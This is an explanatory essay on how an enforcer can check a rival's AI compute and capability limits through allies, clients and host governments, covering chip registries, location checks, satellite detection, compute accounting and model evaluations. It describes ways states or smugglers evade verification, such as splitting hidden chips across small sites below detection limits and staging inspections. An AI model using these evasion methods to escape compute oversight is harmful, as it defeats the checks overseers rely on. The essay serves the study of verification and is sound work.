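# Monitoring a Restricted Actor's AI Compute and Capabilities Through Allies and Other Third Parties

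## The enforcer, the restricted actor and the monitor

In AI policy, verification means finding out whether a government or company keeps to a limit on its artificial intelligence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines it broadly as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Most research on the subject is about two rivals that check each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as an answer to how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was following a bilateral agreement. But a state that sets a limit often cannot check compliance itself, so it relies on evidence from a third party, such as an ally, a state that depends on it for protection, or the government of a country where the chips are located.

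Suppose a large power forbids a rival from having more AI computing power than 50,000 chips of a standard type would supply. The large power has satellites but very few people inside the rival's territory. A neighbouring state shares the rival's language, trades with it every day and pays informants in its ministries and its electricity company. The neighbour's intelligence service tells the large power whether the rival is keeping within the limit. The large power is the enforcer, which upholds the limit and decides how to respond to a breach. The rival is the restricted actor, which in other cases could be a company or an armed group. The neighbour is the monitor, which gathers or passes on evidence and has no say in the response, though it will be affected by the consequences.

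### What a compute limit counts

The example caps computing power, or "compute", because compute is easier to check than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that advanced AI requires compute, and that compute takes up physical space, can be measured and can be withheld by suppliers. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. A state could instead set a capability limit, which restricts what the rival's AI systems are able to do, but that needs quite different evidence.

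AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI systems perform in bulk. Operators install them in data centres, which are buildings with the large power supply and cooling that the chips need. 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts. The chips do two kinds of work. In training, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. In inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks while its parameters stay fixed. The *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart survey notes that most chips that can run a model can also train one (both documents are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit). A count of chips therefore does not show whether they are used for training or inference.

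Three units appear in nearly every proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, define all of them:

- A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.
- Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in American export controls, rates a chip's speed. It equals the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second times the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long would get the same score.
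- An H100-equivalent is computing power with a TPP of 15,824, whatever mix of chips supplies it.

The number of chips an actor has determines how long it would take to reach a cap on training. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would allow nobody more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s at peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years of continuous use to reach 10^24. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the American chip rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would reach 10^24 in a little over two weeks at peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that chips run at half their peak, which would double both times. For comparison, they estimate that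 training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Limits by consent and limits by imposition

The restricted actor may have agreed to the limit, usually in a treaty. Alternatively, the enforcer may have imposed it through export controls (rules requiring sellers to get a licence before shipping certain goods) or sanctions (bans on dealing with particular countries, companies or people). Almost everything a monitor can do depends on whether the limit was agreed or imposed.

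When a restricted actor consents to monitoring under a treaty, it declares its chips, and inspectors can visit its data centres, count the hardware and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart judge that such visits could begin immediately with existing technology, while the remote alternative, chips that report their own location, still needs better protection against tampering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

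A rival under an imposed limit has not agreed to it, so it has no obligation to make declarations or accept visits. Its secrecy is weak evidence of anything, since it would probably guard its data centres in any case. Often the rule is broken by a dealer who resold the chips or a data-centre operator who rented them out without a licence, rather than by the rival itself. The monitor can only audit its own territory, where it has legal authority over ports, resellers and data centres, or spy on the rival's. In the running example, a treaty might let the neighbour's engineers join an inspection team, whereas under export controls the neighbour searches its own warehouses and runs its informants.

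The same limit can belong to both types. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues binds its parties by consent but denies AI chips to states that don't join, so it works as an embargo on them.

No AI treaty with a cap on compute is in force, and the nearest recent steps fall well short of one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, but without enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), the signatories commit to protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains. These commitments do not limit how much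 compute anyone may hold. After that month's congressional elections, the podcast host Wiblin still described an AI treaty with China as something Washington might some day push for, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist.

The only current examples of third-party compute monitoring therefore come from export controls, which are imposed rather than agreed. Treaty verification has so far only been proposed, though some of the proposals are detailed. Scher and Thiergart accept that a treaty may be unnecessary for a time if strong export controls and very good security around AI models preserve the American lead.

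### Who can act as monitor

An allied monitor is a security partner of the enforcer but sets its own policy. It can decline a request and publicly dispute what the evidence means.

A client monitor depends on the enforcer for protection, money or technology, so the enforcer can press it to monitor more closely than an ally would. But this dependence also gives the client reasons to report whatever keeps the support coming.

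A host government governs the territory where the restricted actor, its suppliers or its rented computers operate. Its particular asset is the legal authority to open a container, demand a customer list or make disclosure a condition of doing business. For example, Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A host government also collects taxes and receives investment from the businesses it would be policing.

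These descriptions can overlap. The neighbour in the example is an allied monitor if it has a defence pact with the enforcer, and it also becomes a host government once the rival's companies rent chips in its data centres.

A neutral inspectorate differs from all of these because the restricted actor has accepted it too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes, agrees the details of inspection with each country it visits. No such body exists for AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the difficulty of finding a third party that everyone trusts as one reason to build verification into the hardware itself. Even the inspecting body in the draft treaty would answer to a council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, and both powers would keep their own intelligence efforts running. An ally, a client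 or a host government may have sources that no inspectorate would be allowed to run, but it has no mandate from the restricted actor, who can dismiss its findings as the enforcer's propaganda.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose the rival in the example has signed a treaty and declares 45,000 H100-equivalents in four data centres, under its cap of 50,000. A monitor has to check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the four sites hold and do what the rival says, and whether it is complete, meaning that the rival has no other sites. If the rival has another 15,000 H100-equivalents in a converted factory, its total is 60,000 and it has broken the limit, even though everything it said about the four sites is true.

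Baker and colleagues organise all of AI verification around this division, and they split completeness further into two checks. A verifier must confirm that all activity inside known data centres is accounted for, because an undeclared training run can take place in a declared data centre. The verifier must separately confirm that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

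Inspection is well suited to checking that a declaration is correct, but much less to checking that it is complete, because inspectors need to know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that a regime unable to find hidden sites oversees only the compute that its subjects choose to show. Monitors need not search everywhere if they can show that no chips could have reached an undeclared site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists what they would have to rule out: factories that under-report their output, undeclared machines or whole undeclared factories, and diversion of finished chips from data centres, storage, transit or the plants that are supposed to destroy them.

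The questions of correctness and completeness still apply under an imposed limit, although the rival declares nothing. Buyers and data-centre operators instead declare where the chips will be and who will use them. An end-use check, which is a visit or audit to confirm such a declaration, tests correctness. Checking completeness means looking for chips that were shipped with false papers or none, and local intelligence is most useful here. A shipping clerk or an electrician may know about a site that no document mentions.

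### False alarms and missed violations

A monitor can err by reporting a violation that did not happen (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that did (a missed violation).

Monitors can easily raise false alarms because AI facilities resemble other kinds of facility. A site that draws 10 megawatts around the clock may be a data centre, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and large hospitals produce similar loads. The neighbour's informant in the electricity company could honestly report the converted factory as a hidden data centre when it is mining bitcoin. If the enforcer then imposes penalties, it punishes a rival that was complying and gives that rival less reason to keep complying.

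Missed violations are harder to count, since nobody has a list of them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a rare measurement, from a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four cases are too few to fix a detection limit, and an intelligence agency may well do better. Still, the result suggests that a careful rival would split its extra 15,000 H100-equivalents among several buildings. The chips draw about 15 megawatts in one building, which is within the range the program detected, but only about 1.5 megawatts each in ten buildings, which is within the range it missed.

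With the same sources, a monitor can usually miss fewer violations only by making more false accusations, and vice versa. If the neighbour reports every suspicious load on the grid, it will miss little but accuse often. Waiting for a photograph of the racks would mean it is rarely wrong, but its reports would often be late. The enforcer and the neighbour may disagree about which error is worse, and formal models of bias start from that disagreement.

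### Why an enforcer delegates, and what it gives up

Access is usually the first reason to use a third party. Koopmanschap and Barten sort methods of finding hidden data centres by the cooperation they need. A state can use satellites without help, but it needs permission to fly aircraft through another state's airspace, unless it does so covertly, and it needs a utility's help to get electricity records. Their analysis covers technical feasibility and leaves aside sovereignty and law, the obstacles that a well-placed third party removes. A host government can order its utilities to hand over the records. The neighbour in the example gets the rival's records from its informant.

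Language matters because evidence about data centres appears in planning notices, job advertisements and contractors' gossip. An analyst who grew up nearby will notice when a textile firm starts hiring cooling engineers. Cost also favours using third parties. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An enforcer could send its own people to look at a few hundred large sites but not tens of thousands of small ones, whereas local inspectors are already there. Working through a neighbour also gives the enforcer deniability. If the rival arrests a courier, the courier worked for the neighbour, so the enforcer can continue its own talks with the rival.

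In return, the enforcer loses control of the evidence. It typically receives a summary without access to the informant, so it cannot question the source or judge how the summary was made. It also cannot freely show the evidence to others, because the neighbour can forbid publication to protect its people. Baker and colleagues list third parties' difficulty in checking national intelligence as a drawback of using it for verification, and this restriction makes second-hand intelligence even harder to check. The enforcer also reveals some of what it knows whenever it makes a specific request. If it asks the neighbour to watch a particular factory, the neighbour and anyone who has penetrated its intelligence service learn that the factory is under suspicion.

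The enforcer also has difficulty interpreting a lack of reports from the neighbour. It knows where its own officers looked when they report nothing, but a neighbour that reports nothing may have searched and found the rival compliant, may not have searched, or may have found the fifth site and decided that a crisis on its border would be worse for it than the rival's extra chips.

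## Checking a limit on computing power

A neighbour's failure to report a violation is evidence of compliance only if the neighbour would have noticed one. With a limit on computing power, that depends mainly on the size of the violation and which part of the checking the neighbour has taken on. Koopmanschap and Barten split the checking into three problems: making sure new chips go only to monitored buildings, finding existing chips outside those buildings, and making sure nobody uses the monitored chips to break the rules. For each problem, they ask at what size of facility the solution stops working. They conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first as the limit gets lower, because the other two tasks start from chips that are already known.

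If monitors could track every new chip to its destination, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the limit takes effect. An enforcer that relies on export controls does not have such complete tracking, because manufacturers had sold millions of AI chips before anyone tried to track them.

### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The supply chain depends on TSMC, which also dominates packaging; on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron); and on ASML, the only producer of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors can therefore start counting chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each chip through testing and packaging to the building that houses it. They consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible today and note that governments could halt production altogether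 in the worst case. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many data centres, so a large run may not need a large building.

The basic tool is a registry, a database of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Someone must then check whether the chips are at their listed locations. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten checks that could be in place within about a year. They write mainly for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that administers export controls, and propose that it set up such a registry.

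In the least intrusive check, an auditor reviews the paperwork for a random sample of chips, comparing the export licence with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, partly because people can forge documents and partly because chips become harder to trace once they are resold. Nvidia sells through a handful of large distributors, which supply small resellers scattered around the world. Avellar and Grunewald say that once a foreign company owns the chips, tracking them may be impractical without a formal arrangement with that company's government.

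A visit to the data centre is much stronger evidence, provided the inspectors have a list of what should be there. It is also expensive and can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly staging an inspection after the equipment had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the machines work and to check the credentials of whoever shows them round.

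They also suggest a cheaper alternative, in which owners send chips in for inspection instead of inspectors visiting the site. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip that arrives in time was very probably in the country when the request went out. Small samples are enough to detect large diversions. If a tenth of the chips in a shipment are missing, 29 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the same chance takes about 300 requests. Either number would be a small burden for a big data centre, but might be an inconvenience for a small one.

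On-chip location checks require no travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. A quick reply shows that the chip is close, but a slow one could be due to distance or a slow network. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the method's results are harder to fake than a position reported by the device or inferred from an internet address. Because the reply goes straight to the server, the method could also help an enforcer check its own monitor.

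Avellar and Grunewald cite cost estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little for a chipmaker. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The main gap is in transit, because a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. If a shipment goes missing before then, the registry shows only that some chips are overdue to check in.

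The secret key is a second weakness. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the relevant security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone who physically holds the chip. They propose to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The order also changes with a starting number that the server picks each time, so a stored answer is useless. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

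The result is promising, but it comes from a small sample and concerns identity rather than location. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, that would be enough time for light to travel to a point more than 4,000 kilometres away and back. Tee and Happel say steady timing is required, but their tests measured how well the fingerprints match.

### Finding hidden facilities

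Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about a million chips. They start from *AI Chip Owners*, a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. It identifies the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies that the database does not break down, and 3.36 million belong to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

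This bound is looser than it appears. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the figures in H100-equivalents, so they are not counts of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data describes dividing up total sales using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the big companies' capital spending, so nobody traced individual chips. The data also show who owns the chips, not where they are, and owners often rent them to others.

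The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That range is 26 times as wide as the 50,000-chip cap in the running example. An ownership count like this is good for comparing great powers, but it cannot show whether a particular actor is keeping to a cap.

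Satellite images can show whether a building is an AI data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, three features together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert that into the power available to the computers. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing this figure by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server. One building at Google's Omaha site had seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts. It also names Google DeepMind as the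 likely user but labels this speculative.

Not all estimates are this good. Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The rival in the example declares 45,000 H100-equivalents under a cap of 50,000. If an analyst using satellite images also arrived at 45,000, the true number could easily be anywhere from 32,000 to 63,000, and uncertainty about which chips the site uses would widen that range. Satellite images can therefore confirm that a large site exists and show roughly how large it is, but they can't show whether a rival near the cap is complying with it.

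Heat images also show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that it says reveals activity inside a major American data centre. The data centre belongs to a bitcoin miner, and heat images do not show what the computers are working on.

Visibility then falls off quickly with size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider three sizes:

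- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, a facility needs large water-cooled plant, typically with cooling towers, on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. That combination is odd. In the United States 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones.
- At 1,000, it can use air-cooled chillers of the sort found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
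- At 100, it fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing outside gives it away.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites mostly detect facilities above 10 megawatts and that detection gets much harder below that. The empirical support is Clymer's small test, in which the largest of the four missed sites drew 3.2 megawatts. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the drop in detection could come anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis, but their separate argument from cooling equipment supports the same conclusion without relying on Clymer's data.

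Two factors raise the limit. First, all of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if an operator is trying to, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Second, newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would power about 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the number of H100s it can power. A detection limit that stays fixed in megawatts therefore lets more computing power go undetected as chips improve.

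Other remote methods do not solve this problem. The traffic that identifies a training run passes between chips inside the site, and little of it reaches the outside network. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they are useful mainly for checking a site that is already under suspicion.

### Watching how known chips are used

The monitor has to establish what the chips in a known building are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. They class satellite images and open-source research as supplements to these layers.

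| Layer | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A log of what the chip did | Unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the activity measured | Needs separate trusted computers and methods still under research |
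| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Adversarial, and hard for outsiders to check |

Power readings show how hard the chips are working, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell training from other work by those readings alone if a well-resourced state wanted to mislead the monitor. They think it might be feasible if the monitor could see the code for a while and learn how each kind of work affects the readings.

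Meter readings become more useful as part of what researchers call compute accounting. The operator declares every job that its chips ran. A verifier takes a sample of the jobs, reruns parts of them on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results. The verifier uses the reruns to check that the declared jobs are real, and the meter readings to check that those jobs account for everything the chips did. If the unaccounted chip time is too short for a forbidden training run, the operator has kept to the limit.

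Inspectors have to account for almost all of a site's computing. Suppose one of the rival's declared sites has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, slightly less than a tenth of the total. Inspectors who had confirmed nine-tenths of the site's work therefore still couldn't rule out a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart also call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", since the reruns expose models and data that both governments regard as secrets.

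They are more hopeful about restricting what chips can do. Chips training a model together must continually exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model that answers questions in text sends out very little. A group of, say, 128 chips could therefore communicate freely with each other but have only a very low-bandwidth connection to everything else. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Someone would have to inspect the cables, but this approach needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

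Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research advances substantially. The three layers that rely on people are closest to ready. The hardware layers also require the operator's consent or a government able to compel it, so an enforcer that has imposed its limit on an unwilling rival cannot use them inside the rival's territory. It may be able to make similar checks where the rival rents chips abroad. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider allocates to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective, and nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

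### What only a local party can supply

Epoch, which works almost entirely from open sources, seldom finds a data centre by scanning satellite images. It usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or a filing. For example, it learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from a *New York Times* report, then searched satellite images of the county and matched the buildings to an Amazon site it knew in Indiana. By December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments put permits online and companies talk to the press. In a country where permits aren't published and companies don't talk to the press, the leads must come from somebody with access to offices and people.

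Building and environmental permits are probably the most informative documents. An application to install backup diesel generators usually lists the number of generators and the power each supplies, and the permit file may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. However, plans change, and the generators' total capacity does not always match the site's power demand. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six sources that gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

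Electricity records show how much power a site uses and at what hours. Data centres draw a steady load, but so do many other customers, including the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American energy officials have identified in the United States. A utility's records therefore yield only a list of candidates, which the monitor has to shorten using other sources, such as a company register. Suppose that 1,000 customers in a province draw a steady megawatt and that the register shows 950 of them to be hospitals, hotels and the like. The neighbour's officers can visit the remaining 50, whereas an enforcer with only satellite images would have no reason to look at any of the 1,000.

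Before a sale, exporters could also use registers to check whether the buyer is owned by someone on a restricted list. Avellar and Grunewald rate a thorough version of this check as moderately effective. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use of the chips with its line of business. Neither check shows where the chips go after the sale.

Customs records are most useful when investigators can compare two countries' records of the same trade. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is a reason to investigate this trade, but it does not prove smuggling, because countries differ in how they count goods that pass through them. Only the two customs services can open the individual declarations to see who shipped what.

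Only staff and informants can routinely say who uses the machines and for what. But Koopmanschap and Barten observe that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so local information becomes less useful as sites shrink, as satellite imagery does, though perhaps more slowly. At a 1-megawatt site, only a few people may know its purpose, and a monitor with no contact among them would have only the meter readings.

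Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and that the agency then began to consider a much wider range of information about each state.

### The thresholds in treaty proposals

How much this matters depends on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and three proposals from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table's third column gives the number of H100s that would reach the banned level in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, and the power they would draw at 1 kilowatt each. The last column converts limits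 on processing speed into H100s.

| Proposal | Training runs banned above | H100s needed in 100 days | Licence or monitoring from | Limit on the size of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 290 (0.3 MW) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored site required above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 (3 MW) | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 (290 MW) | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from about 100; ban above about 10,000 |
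| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 (290 MW) | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from about 1,000; ban above about 100,000 |

Satellites could help enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP, because breaking it within a reasonable time takes an enormous site or group of sites. Facilities no larger than those Clymer's program missed could break the other two bans. Scher and colleagues chose their low figure because, they argue, nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms keep raising what a given amount can achieve. They would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Better algorithms create pressure to lower any limit, including the two at 10^27, so a treaty that is easy to verify at first may not stay that way.

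The 16-H100 rule sets an even lower limit. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts and cost around $500,000 in 2025, and no remote method can find them. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies and police to find them through a combination of supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. But possession itself violates the rule, so an officer who discovers 200 chips in an unregistered warehouse does not need to establish what they were computing.

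### A worked example at 12 million TPP

The American rule of November 2026 uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is large enough to matter for training and small enough to test the methods above. The calculation has four steps:

1. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 is about 758 chips.
2. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip they draw about 0.75 megawatts. Epoch's rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which is 700 watts for an H100, gives slightly more than 1 megawatt.
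3. Their combined peak speed is 758 × 989 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 40% of peak they perform 3 × 10^17.
4. Dividing 10^24 by 3 × 10^17 gives 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days.

This assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. At that speed, the run would take about 19 days.

A site of this size could therefore pass Scher and colleagues' proposed monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under ten hours and break their proposed ban in less than six weeks. It would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a century to reach 10^27. Its speed would require a licence under *A Narrow Path* but not under Aguirre's proposal.

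No enforcer could check a limit at this level by satellite. Clymer's program missed sites that draw less power than this one and sites that draw more. The cooling equipment would look normal on a hotel, and daily satellite passes would give the enforcer only 39 days to notice anything. Baker and colleagues also had larger operations in mind for their six layers, with thousands of chips running for several months.

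A chip purchase is easier to detect than the building that houses the chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 758 H100s cost about $24 million, and an order of that size produces invoices, bank transfers and customs declarations in every country it passes through. If the rival rents the chips instead, there is no shipment to find, and the best evidence is the data-centre operator's customer list, which the host government can demand to see.

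## Checking a limit on what AI systems can do

A customer list can show that the rival rented 758 chips, but not how capable a model it trained on them. Suppose the treaty in the running example also limits capabilities, barring either side from having an AI system that can break into a company's network and take it over without human help. The rival could break this rule while staying under its cap of 50,000 chips, or exceed the cap without having such a system.

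To check this kind of limit, the neighbour has to see the model at work, in a test or in real use. A model is a set of files, so monitors have no object to count, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. What the neighbour observes shows only the minimum that a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network has the forbidden ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. The rival may also never have released its best model, in which case outsiders cannot test it at all.

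Consent would solve only part of the problem. Scher and Thiergart write that countries evaluating each other's models must also make sure the right model is tested, protect both sides' secrets, and have tests that work. They suggest handling the first two difficulties with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Verifiers would confirm that the model inside is the one the developer trained or deployed. But the weak tamper protection of today's chips is a problem here too. As for the tests, Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluation too young to verify many important properties.

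### What each kind of evidence can prove

Testers learn most from "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights, the parameters that training produces. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government institute, downloaded the model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai could not see the questions or alter the model during the test. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Success at a task under these conditions proves that the model can do it. Anyone with enough chips can run such tests, so the enforcer does not need a neighbour's help.

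If a model's weights are not public, testers have to send their questions to a hosted service. The operator can then read the questions, block some of them or put a different model behind the same name. CAISI warns that tests through such services may give different results from its own tests. In July 2026, CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before the planned release of its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on a single set of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than for other models.

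Observed use shows what a system can do outside a laboratory. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The breach is in one respect stronger evidence than a test, because real banks have defenders and practice networks usually don't. However, it doesn't show how much of the work the attacker did by hand. It also doesn't implicate DeepSeek or the Chinese state, because anyone can download the model. The victims have the logs, so an ally that suffers many attacks may have evidence that the enforcer lacks. Military use would also leave evidence, such as a drone recovered after a strike, but only after the rival had used the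 system.

Research papers and job advertisements indicate what a laboratory is working on. A paper can prove that its authors know a method, and a series of advertisements for specialists in breaking into phones would suggest what the work is for. Neither shows how well an unreleased model performs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may be as important to track as chips and data centres. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 and needed much less infrastructure than American models. The article also warns that a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

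Only people inside the laboratory, or someone who has hacked its computers, can report on a model that the rival keeps secret. An employee may know that a model passed an internal test, but a copy of the test report would be better evidence than the employee's memory. However, a source who can copy the report can probably copy research secrets too. AI Frontiers points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to catch up, so the rival has reason to treat both as theft.

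### Government tests of Chinese models

The United States restricts Chinese developers' access to chips and wants to know how far behind they are, although they are not under a capability limit. Several of them publish their model weights, which makes them about the easiest case for an outside evaluator.

CAISI combines many tests into one score with a method from school examinations, item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

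p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

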